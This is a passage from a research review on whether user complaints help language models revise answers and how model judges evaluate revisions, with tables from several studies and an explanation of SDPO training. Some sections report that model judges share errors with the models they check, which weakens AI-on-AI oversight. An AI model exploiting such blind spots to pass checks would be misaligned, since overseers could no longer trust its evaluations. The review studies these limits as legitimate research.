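| Item swapped | 85.1% | 94.8% | 47.4% | 83.1% |
| Logic reversed | 88.5% | 95.5% | 49.4% | 82.1% |
| Average | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |

The paper's figures for Qwen's gain are somewhat inconsistent. The table shows a gain of 32 percentage points, and the discussion matches it, describing the benefit across both models as 9% to 32%. But the paper also gives Qwen's average rates as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, a gain of 35 points. Including creative writing prompts raised the gains to 19.8 points for Gemini and 36.3 for Qwen, but human checkers found that the planted faults worked less well in stories, where a change may not make the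 text wrong.

Gemini could recover most of the content of these corrections on its own. Without feedback, it repaired about nine faults for every ten it repaired with feedback, compared with about six for Qwen. Feedback reduced the remaining failures by about two thirds for both models, from 13.7% to 4.4% for Gemini and from 50.8% to 19.2% for Qwen.

Gemini's repair rate might have been lower if the errors had come from another source instead of Gemini itself. It had no memory of what it had changed, but a model asked to invent a plausible error might choose the kind it also tends to look for.

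Without feedback, Gemini sometimes failed even on a second attempt. The researchers took cases in which it had fixed the fault only with feedback, and had it revise the failed version again, both with and without the feedback. In 123 cases, the second revision succeeded only with the feedback. However, the test stopped at two attempts, and a developer could run far more.

### Real complaints

The second half of the study used 1,000 complaints from real conversations in the ShareLM collection. All had passed the filter for feedback relevant to everyone, which kept complaints about factual errors, flawed reasoning, safety problems or missing information and removed personal ones such as "make it shorter".

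Gemini's resolution rate rose from 70% without feedback to 89% with it, and Qwen's rose from 26% to 53%. Without feedback, both models did much worse here than on the planted faults, so these complaints were harder to anticipate even after the filter had removed the personal ones. Qwen also made less use of the feedback, which eliminated about 36% of its failures, compared with 63% of Gemini's.

Leaving out personal requests probably made the measured gain much smaller. If Gemini met 20% of the personal requests without feedback and 90% with it, the gain across all complaints would be about 46 percentage points instead of 19. Those two rates are invented, but the true gain across unfiltered complaints is very likely larger than the measured one.

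The feedback did not always help. In 215 of the 1,000 cases, only Gemini's revision with feedback addressed the complaint. The overall gain was about 190 cases, so in around 25 cases only the revision without feedback must have addressed it. Some of these may be errors by the model judge, but a complaint can also lead a model to change the wrong thing.

### What "that's wrong" adds

Real users often give less help than the imagined ones did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried two less informative replies on 100 prompts for each kind of fault, one that pointed out the problem without giving the solution and one that indicated only that something was wrong.

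| Feedback | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table, because the rates without feedback come from the larger experiment. In a breakdown for Gemini, the starting rate was 81.7%, rising to 84.9% with the weakest reply and 90.9% when the reply identified the problem. By those figures, identifying the problem added 9.2 points, not 6.5.

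In both sets of figures, a bare complaint helped about a third as much as a full correction, mostly by prompting the models to use what they already knew. Every answer in the experiment had a fault, so the researchers could have put the same complaint in the instructions every time. Some replies gave a small hint, since the examples for missing details included "Incomplete."

Outside the experiment, many answers are correct, so the same complaint would carry information about which ones are wrong. A developer can't get that benefit by telling the model that every answer is wrong, because the model might then spoil correct ones. Even in the experiment, a bare complaint lowered Gemini's resolution rate for reversed causes from 84.8% to 79.6%, though a drop this small may be due to chance.

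Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested directly whether models leave such knowledge unused. Tsui put the same error either at the start of the model's own answer or in the user's message, and recorded how often the model reached the right result. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in this success rate when the error is in the model's own answer. A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message and 40% of the same errors in its own answer would have a blind spot of 50%.

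Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. That word gives no information about the maths problem, so the models must already have been able to make the correction. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data, in which answers seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

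However, most of these errors had been planted in good answers. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own work, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This makes sense, since a model often makes a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it, whereas it might never have made a planted error itself.

In the first half of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, Gemini and Qwen repaired planted faults, and in the second they revised answers from other chatbots, so neither model revised its own mistakes. Without feedback, models would probably repair fewer of their own natural errors, so feedback could contribute more, provided that the models could use it.

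### Supplying the standard

Sometimes a model can improve an answer but lacks the criteria the person will use to judge it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the ability to revise from knowledge of the criteria. It contains 1,000 problems, including law exam questions, humanities essays and advanced maths, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every requirement. The table shows two models' pass rates on the first answer and after four rounds of revision.

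| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Revised without help | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Revised with the checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Revised with a list of the requirements it had missed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Revising without help barely improved the answers of either model, or of most of the 34 models that the researchers tested. A checklist of requirements helped greatly, even though it did not identify which ones the previous answer had failed. For both models, it provided about two thirds or more of the benefit of the full feedback. Much of that benefit therefore came from learning what a good answer required rather than what was wrong with the previous one.

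A developer could supply a standard like this once, before the model writes anything, without needing a person to react to each answer, but someone would still have to know the standard. Some of the checklists came from the institutions that set the exams. Language models drafted most of the others from reference answers, and the researchers then corrected the drafts. A requirement based on a reference answer can reveal part of the solution, so some of the checklist's benefit may come from ordinary hints.

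Lee and colleagues also tried revealing only half of each checklist. The models dealt well with the requirements they could see but made little progress on the rest. This suggests that pointing out a few faults may not lead a model to find all the others, although models have improved since this study.

### Feedback that a model fails to use

Feedback can be informative even when the resolution rate is low. The chatbots in the LMSYS logs received the users' complaints and wrote new answers, but the reward model that Liu and colleagues used scored these higher than the originals only 58% of the time, even when it was shown the complaint. For WildChat, where the chatbots were versions of GPT, the figure was 74%.

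In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this failure under nearly ideal conditions. A model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and when an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution, but the researchers masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

Detailed feedback helped much more than feedback that only said the answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of problems from a difficult school maths competition, 26.7 percentage points more than with the simpler feedback. On graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points more. This gain was smaller partly because those questions are multiple choice, so repeated feedback that an answer is wrong narrows down the options, although models often stuck to the same one or two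 choices.

No model did as well as it would have if it had followed all the good feedback it received. On the maths competition, even the best models fell 15–25% short of that level. Jiang and colleagues attributed most of the strongest model's remaining errors to its failure to take in clear, accurate feedback. Models did worst on multiplication with deliberately unfamiliar rules, where none got above 20% after ten attempts.

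A preliminary test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how much this can affect the comparison. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, about 400 planted faults to repair. It repaired 48.5% without feedback, almost the same as Qwen, but only 54.7% when the reply explained how to fix the fault. If they had tested only that model, they might have concluded that such feedback was nearly useless. The difference between the two revisions measures how much of the information in the feedback a particular model uses, which can be much less than the feedback contains.

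### Knowing what to complain about

Gemini, not a person, wrote all the feedback on planted faults. It had the correct answer, so every complaint accurately described a real fault. The experiment therefore shows that knowing where an error is helps a model fix it, but not that people would have noticed the error or that the knowledge had to come from a person.

Real users often react without knowing whether an answer is right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models on attempts that a simulated user seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test where the customer could not see whether the agent had completed the task, the agent had failed in 80% of the attempts selected this way, and the customer had thanked it. The selection software had interpreted the reactions correctly, but Kongsilp notes that a reaction contains no information the user did not have.

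Users can also object when the answer is right. In the WildChat conversations where the assistant challenged a user's belief, Huang found that users who replied objected 19% of the time when a model judged the assistant correct and 24% when it judged the assistant incorrect. For the simulator based on GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 21% and 49%. If the assistant were wrong in half of these cases, an objection from a real user would raise the chance that it was wrong to only 56%, while one from the simulator would raise it to 70%. Disputes about beliefs are probably an especially unreliable kind of feedback, but an experiment in which every complaint is correct ignores this problem.

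Users usually do not comment on the answer. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 follow-up messages in WildChat. Gemini classed 14.15% as critical, 1.26% as praise and the rest as neutral. Some of the neutral messages must have followed faulty answers, and in those cases the model that wrote the answer would have had to find the fault without help.

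### What counts as success

The definition of success is also a problem for the real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a revision as successful if it addressed what the user had written. This favours the version that had access to the complaint, because only that version was given the criterion it was judged by. The definition is reasonable for planted faults, where the correction matches the fault by design. But a real user may be mistaken, and a revision that follows the complaint can then count as a success while making the answer worse.

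The model judge was also much less reliable on real complaints, where its agreement with human checkers was 0.24 by Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.81 on planted faults. Random errors by the judge would make the two versions look more alike than they are. For example, if the judge passed 95% of successful revisions and 45% of failed ones, true resolution rates of 50% and 88% would appear as 70% and 89%, the figures reported for Gemini. The real gain would then be 38 points rather than the measured 19.

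The judge's errors may not be random. A revision written with access to the complaint is more likely to contain wording that responds to it, and the judge might rate it higher for this even if the problem remains, which would inflate the measured gain. It is fairly certain that seeing the complaint helps, because the gain also appears on the planted faults, where the judge agreed well with people. The size of the gain on real complaints is uncertain.

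A revision can also address a complaint without being a good answer. The judge was instructed to look for new errors, but the human checkers reported that they could not rule them out, because the answers were long and covered varied subjects. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had model judges compare the two revisions as a whole, the judges often preferred the one written without feedback.

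## Why model judges miss what feedback adds

Researchers usually ask a model judge which of two whole answers is better, and seldom check whether a revision fixed a particular fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges in their study were wrong to prefer so many of the revisions written without feedback, and that these errors may be evidence that feedback contains something models lack. The judges were often wrong, at least about planted faults, but inferring from these errors that models lack knowledge is much less justified.

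### When the corrected answer loses

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, and the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family as Flash. Pro received the conversation and the two revisions, with the revisions in random order, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Its instructions mentioned accuracy, helpfulness, clarity and tone, but it did not receive the complaint.

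When both revisions fixed the fault, a judge could reasonably prefer the one written without feedback if it was better in other ways. The researchers therefore recalculated the results for cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault, and counted a tie or a preference for the other revision as a mistake.

The table shows how often Pro preferred the revision written with feedback. The last column follows from the others by arithmetic.

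| Revisions judged | All cases | Only the feedback revision fixed the fault | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Flash | 27.2% | 54.6% (of 205) | about 24% |
| Planted faults, Qwen | 51.2% | 80.8% (of 574) | about 39% |
| Real complaints, Flash | 32.5% | 34.0% (of 215) | about 32% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 35.0% | 54.0% (of 274) | about 28% |

Qwen's resolution rates imply at least 632 such cases among 2,000 planted faults, so some revisions are presumably missing from the count of 574.

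When Pro judged Flash's revisions of planted faults, it chose the corrected answer only slightly more than half the time. It may still have noticed some of the corrections. In the remaining cases it chose the feedback revision only about 24% of the time, so being the only one to fix the fault more than doubled a revision's chance of winning.

For Flash's revisions in response to real complaints, addressing the complaint made almost no difference to the rate (34% against 32%). Pro may have overlooked nearly all the improvements. Or many of the 215 cases may not have been improvements, since human checkers agreed poorly with the model that decided which revisions had addressed a real complaint. But the model's decisions can't have been worthless, because addressing the complaint almost doubled the rate for Qwen's revisions.

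Nobody knows whether people would have done better than the model judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried the comparison with human annotators on a small scale and found it extremely hard.

### Faults a model could not fix alone

The researchers suspected that a model judges badly in the same cases where it revises badly. To test this, they took planted faults that Qwen had fixed only with feedback and had Flash judge Qwen's two revisions of each. They split the cases by how Flash had done when revising the same fault. They could not use Flash's own revisions because, where Flash had fixed a fault both with and without feedback, there was no wrong answer to reject.

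Flash chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed feedback.

The researchers also had each model judge its own revisions in the cases where only feedback had led to a fix. Qwen chose the corrected answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Pro on the same cases. On Flash's cases, Flash chose it 54.4% of the time and Pro 54.6%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to Pro being so much stronger than Qwen that it easily spots what Qwen missed, while sharing many of Flash's limits.

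One comparison fits this explanation less well. Flash scored 72.2% when it judged Qwen's revisions and 54.4% when it judged its own, though both tests used faults that Flash had fixed only with feedback. If its only problem were that it lacked the knowledge to recognise these faults, its score should not have depended so much on which model wrote the revisions. The gap probably arose partly because the faults Qwen could fix with a hint were easier. Flash's uncorrected revisions may also have been better written than Qwen's, and so harder to reject.

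### Polish and correction

Suppose a user wants to delete inactive accounts from a database. A model judge might prefer a revised guide with neat headings, even though its command deletes every account, to a plainer revision that deletes only the inactive ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think serious mistakes of this kind are common.

The researchers took the cases where Flash's revision with feedback fixed the planted fault and its revision without feedback did not. They had a model classify each revision's main improvement as content (facts, completeness or logic), style (tone, concision or formatting) or none. Revisions with feedback had a higher ratio of content to style improvements, and fewer of them improved nothing. The researchers conclude that judges are biased towards style.

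This evidence is weaker than it seems because the sample included only cases in which the feedback revision fixed a content error and the other revision did not. A difference in content was therefore almost guaranteed. The classification also describes the revisions, not the judge's reasons for choosing between them.

Pro also judged the second round of revisions, in which Flash reworked its own uncorrected answers. It preferred a second revision with feedback to the first revision by 51.0% to 37.6%. But when both versions had been revised twice, Pro preferred the one revised without any feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. Even in the 123 cases where only the feedback version had fixed the fault, Pro chose it just 34.2% of the time.

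Pro evidently rated answers higher after an extra round of general rewriting than after a specific repair. The higher ratings might reflect polish, or the rewriting might have made other real improvements. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could vary only the style of one corrected answer and one uncorrected answer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge may miss a reviser's faults even when the two are different models, because language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in two sets of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. In the second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.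 Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and misses everything else. If the weaker model repeats 12 of the judge's 20 mistakes, the judge gives it 72 marks instead of 60. A stronger model that gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80, gets no marks for the other ten. If it also repeats six of the judge's mistakes, it gets 86 marks instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones in this way. A judge can also underrate an answer that a user has corrected, because the correction fixes something the judge gets wrong.

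Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that assessed free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Raw agreement is misleading, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. They used

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

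where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. The calculation uses the probabilities that models give to every option, so it also registers whether they make the same mistake.

Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to be more similar to good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

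In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The results are correlations. They come mostly from 2024 models answering exam-style questions, so the figures may not apply to long answers from current systems.

Shared errors are still easy to find, however. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

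### What a judge does not know or cannot see

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can judge answers to questions it gets wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked six models' answers as correct or incorrect. Model judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs with one of each. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

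| What GPT-4o could consult | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A person's correct answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and it did worse when it consulted its own wrong answers. Giving it a correct answer removed most of the gap between these questions and the ones it could answer, so the harder questions were not much harder to mark when the judge had the solution. With correct answers, the score of Phi 4, a smaller model, rose from −0.08 to 0.75 on the questions it had missed.

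Reference answers written by a model also helped when experts had verified them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement averaged 0.61 across judges given its expert-verified references, compared with 0.69 for human references and 0.46 for none. An expert can sometimes contribute enough by confirming that a model's answer is right. But someone has to check, since the researchers found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or contained invalid reasoning.

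A judge can also fail because it hasn't seen the relevant material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the sources gave no figure. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

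Three model judges whose prices differed by at least a factor of ten were tested on claims drawn from documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Access to the documents affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge did.

Poor judging also made answers worse when a model acted on it. A model's answers initially met 84% of a task's explicit constraints, but they met only 70% after the model revised its answers using reports from a judge that couldn't see the task. The drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which is closer to the position of a judge that hasn't read the user's complaint. By comparison, a plain instruction to revise raised the share to 87%, and an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%.

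Kumar and colleagues work for a company, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standards they set in advance. The difference between judges with and without the documents is large enough to take seriously, but the researchers' finer distinctions need replication.

### From a judge's failure to missing knowledge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that judges' mistakes may reveal why feedback is valuable. Their reasoning has four steps:

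1. Models fail to fix certain faults alone but fix them when they receive feedback.
2. Judges often fail to prefer the fixed answer in the same cases.
3. The feedback therefore carries a signal that is not in the models' weights.
4. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, and repeated self-improvement therefore cannot supply it.

They call this speculation, which is a fair description. Steps 1 and 2 have experimental support, but step 3 doesn't follow from them.

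The study contains the best evidence against step 3. To check the planted faults, the researchers had the judge compare each original answer with its faulty copy. It chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of fault, and failed in fewer than 2% of cases overall. Even if all those failures were among the 205 cases where Flash needed feedback, the judge would have recognised the sound answer in more than three quarters of the 205.

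The model therefore already had the information it needed to recognise most of these faults. When two answers are nearly identical, the one difference is easy to spot, but two long revisions differ in dozens of places, most of them harmless. When Pro preferred the wrong revision, it probably didn't look closely enough at the line that mattered. A user's complaint helps in such cases by directing the model's attention to that line, but the model could have found the fault by searching more thoroughly.

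The repairs that followed a bare complaint support the same conclusion. In two families of small models, Tsui also measured the average difference in a model's internal activations between reading an error as its own and reading the same error as the user's. Shifting the activations along that direction during an answer led models to correct errors they would otherwise have left. Like the word "Wait", this adjustment contains no facts about the particular problem.

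Difficulty may also explain the overlap between failed revisions and failed judgements, since a subtle error in a long program is hard to repair and to notice, even for a model that knows the language perfectly. Flash rated each planted fault as easy, medium or hard to spot when it created it. Comparing its judgements within each rating would show how much of the drop from 87.7% to 72.2% was due to difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues' results are more persuasive here, because supplying the answer restored most of the judge's accuracy on the questions it had missed.

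A signal missing from one model may be present in another. Flash repaired more of the planted faults without feedback than Qwen did with it. Qwen may have fixed a few that Flash missed, but ordinary distillation, in which Qwen is trained on Flash's revisions, could probably supply much of what the feedback did. Step 4 therefore fails for most of Qwen's cases.

Goel and colleagues also found that models can learn from weaker ones. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion weights on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, and average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the labelling models' own average of 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the labelling models'. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A developer could therefore get some of the missing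 signal from a different model, but less of it if models' errors keep becoming more similar.

The researchers' conclusion is more plausible for real complaints. Their filter removed most personal requests, but a complaint that applies to everyone can still reveal something the prompt left unclear, such as which version of a program most people now use. A judge that hasn't seen the complaint may then make a mistake because it doesn't know what the user meant, even if it can compare answers well. In that case, the feedback would contain new information, but we would already know this from the prompt's ambiguity and would learn little more from the judge's mistake.

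A stricter test would give the model many attempts to repair each fault, then show it corrected and uncorrected answers that differ only in that fault. Where the model could neither repair nor recognise the fault, it may well lack the necessary knowledge. Judging from the comparisons with the original answers, this would be true of few of the planted faults. The share could be much higher for real complaints, which are often about the model's own mistakes.

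### Evaluations that could credit feedback

The simplest remedy is to show the judge the complaint. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on the LMSYS data, this raised the win rate of answers that used feedback from 19% to 48%. A one-line complaint might be enough if it identifies the problem, since in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source.

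A model judge that sees a user's complaint may reward obedience to a mistaken user or disregard a user who is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told judges to mark by the new reference. The judges often marked by what they had learned in training instead. Swapped references are artificial, but the same conflict arises when a user reports that a law changed last month, and the judge may mark the answer by its outdated training data.

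Reference answers work well when a question has one correct answer, but they can mislead a model judge when many answers are acceptable. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, showing the judge a good reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from showing it the article, apparently because the judge treated legitimate differences as errors. Travel plans and birthday poems would raise the same problem.

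A checklist written for the specific request is more flexible. If the user complained that the Lisbon plan included a museum in Porto, the list could require every stop to be in Lisbon and leave the rest open. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stating the requirements reduced false alarms more than any other addition to the prompt. But a checklist gives no credit for improvements its author didn't foresee. If researchers write it from the complaint, it also favours the revision whose author had read that complaint.

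Model judges can also make the same errors on individual checklist items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 items that a cheaper kind of judge had marked wrongly in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

Running a program can settle some questions without a model's opinion. Running an installer from both an administrator account and a standard account would reveal a reversed administrator check, however well either revision reads. A developer could also run the program on the input that made a user's copy crash. Such tests show the value of feedback only where its effect is measurable, so they are little help in judging explanations, advice or tone. And if whoever wrote the tests misunderstood what the user wanted, an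 answer could pass them all and still be wrong.

Experts can assess more kinds of answer, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Each question and reference answer in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour to write and verify. Three annotators then marked each model answer. All three agreed on only 54% of the answers, and 14% had no clear verdict. The researchers excluded that 14%, so the model judges' agreement with experts would probably have been lower on the full set.

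*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a more extreme example from the Thai bar exam, where three examiners scored the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave the 1 accepted the general conclusion but thought the answer left out the decisive section of the law. Three model judges scored it between 5.5 and 6.0. They agreed with one another much more closely than the examiners did, but their agreement doesn't show which examiner's standard was right.

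When feedback is about a person's own needs, that person may be the best judge of the revision. A developer could show the user both revisions, without revealing which one had used the complaint, and ask which is better. The user could then give credit to a vegan recipe that every other method might treat as an odd response to a request for pasta. But few users would stay to answer, and those who did would tend to notice more readily whether a revision addressed their complaint than whether it introduced a new mistake. Users also can't confirm a repair they don't understand. Someone who asked for help with a database may be happy with either of two commands until they discover that one has deleted accounts.

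## Training on what users say next

A complaint can improve the next answer in a conversation, but the improvement ends with the conversation unless the developer changes the model's weights. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revised answers rather than models trained on them, so their results don't show whether any benefit from the feedback would last. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten after complaints and got mixed results. Newer methods use the user's message more directly, and a few studies include a control that helps separate what users contributed from what the training would have achieved without them.

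### The hindsight policy

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model often answers better once it has read the user's reaction. The paper divides each exchange into the conversation up to and including the user's request (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). Researchers in reinforcement learning call a model a policy and write it π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. The probability that the model gives answer y after reading x is then π_θ(y | x). The hindsight policy, π_θ(y | x, o), has the same weights, but its prompt also contains the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide.

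The method, which they call Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains the model to behave without the message as it would have behaved with it:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The developer adds the reply to the original prompt and runs the model over the answer it has already given. The model writes nothing new. It only recalculates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) would have been.
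3. For each token, the developer subtracts the original log-probability from the new one.
4. An update to the weights makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.

The difference in step 3 is the token's advantage:

A_i = log π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i),

where y_i is the token in position i and y_<i stands for all the tokens before it.

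In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in the prompt and 0.05 with it. The comma's advantage is ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48, so the update makes the comma less likely and the model more likely to stop after "YES". A token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5 would have an advantage of 1.61. This method can lower the probability of the words after "YES" without lowering that of "YES" itself, whereas the reward model in RLHF gives the whole answer a single score.

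The same method can be written as a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = Σ_i KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i)).

The bar means that the hindsight policy stays fixed during each update, so the ordinary model moves towards it. If stopping was the only alternative to the comma, this position contributes 0.6 log(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.95) = 1.14 to the loss. It would contribute nothing if the two distributions matched. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that updating with the advantages is equivalent, averaged over the model's own answers, to following the gradient of this loss.

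### Where new information can enter

The ordinary model and the hindsight policy share their weights and the conversation so far, but the hindsight policy is also given the user's next message, o. Without o, the two distributions would be identical, every advantage would be zero and the weights would not change. If the model wrote the answer itself, the answer adds no information about what the user wants, so anything that training adds about this user's wishes has to come from o.

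However, an update can depend on the user's message o without adding information that the model lacked. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the hindsight policy may favour an answer that the model could have found by checking its work. Training would then make the better answer more likely on the first attempt, as in self-improvement methods that use no feedback. The instruction that introduces the message might have this effect by itself.

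In the experiments with real conversations, the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the models in training, so the answers could also carry outside information. They could not change the weights on their own, but a user's message might lead the model to reinforce something good in them. The researchers did check that simple imitation was not responsible for the results. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its score on one benchmark from 37.9 to 18.9.

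The paper also argues that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO increases the user's unstated satisfaction. One assumption is that the hindsight policy treats the message as evidence and favours the answers most likely to have prompted it. A policy that did this literally would often make faulty answers more probable, because people complain about a broken rule mainly after answers that break it. SDPO can work only because the model treats the message as guidance instead, so its success depends on how well the model interprets complaints.

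### Results on real conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for a revision. About 6,000 contained no user reply to a model's answer. The other 14,000 provided around 50,000 exchanges for training. The researchers also trained a model on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

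AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, with an adjustment for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Arena-Hard v2 has one section of difficult maths and coding questions and another for creative writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, writing | MMLU-Pro |
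|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test after training on WildFeedback. Its 1.1-point gain on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, amounts to about six more correct answers, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained less than two points on every test. The researchers suggest that SDPO works best when a model can reliably interpret what users say, though the smaller Qwen model had the biggest single gain.

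Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and a slight loss on maths and coding. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. About 55% of messages after the first were new requests, and 36% retried the earlier request with some feedback. A new request usually contains little information about the previous answer, so most of the random sample gave the model little to learn from, and the weaker results are unsurprising.

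GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard ones. Model judges often miss specific corrections and may favour general polish, so these scores could understate the value of the feedback or reflect only a change in style. On IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which don't rely on a judge's opinion, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.1 and 0.8 points. I would therefore treat the general improvement as real but small, pending repeated training runs.

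Comparing models before and after training also can't show whether the improvement came from the content of the messages. WildFeedback worked better than the same amount of random conversation, which is weak evidence that the content mattered, but the two samples may differ in subject as well as in feedback. The researchers also inspected the advantages in some illustrative exchanges. When the next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, the advantages were close to zero. Occasionally they were slightly positive, particularly for tokens the model had been uncertain about. Reinforcing uncertain choices is a form of sharpening, and even weak reinforcement might have a noticeable effect over 50,000 exchanges.

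### Preferences that the prompt cannot reveal

Kleine Buening and colleagues found much larger effects when they trained a model for one user with specific preferences. Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a simulated user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. Qwen3-8B played the user, commenting briefly on each summary, and judged the results. The trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% of the time after 200.

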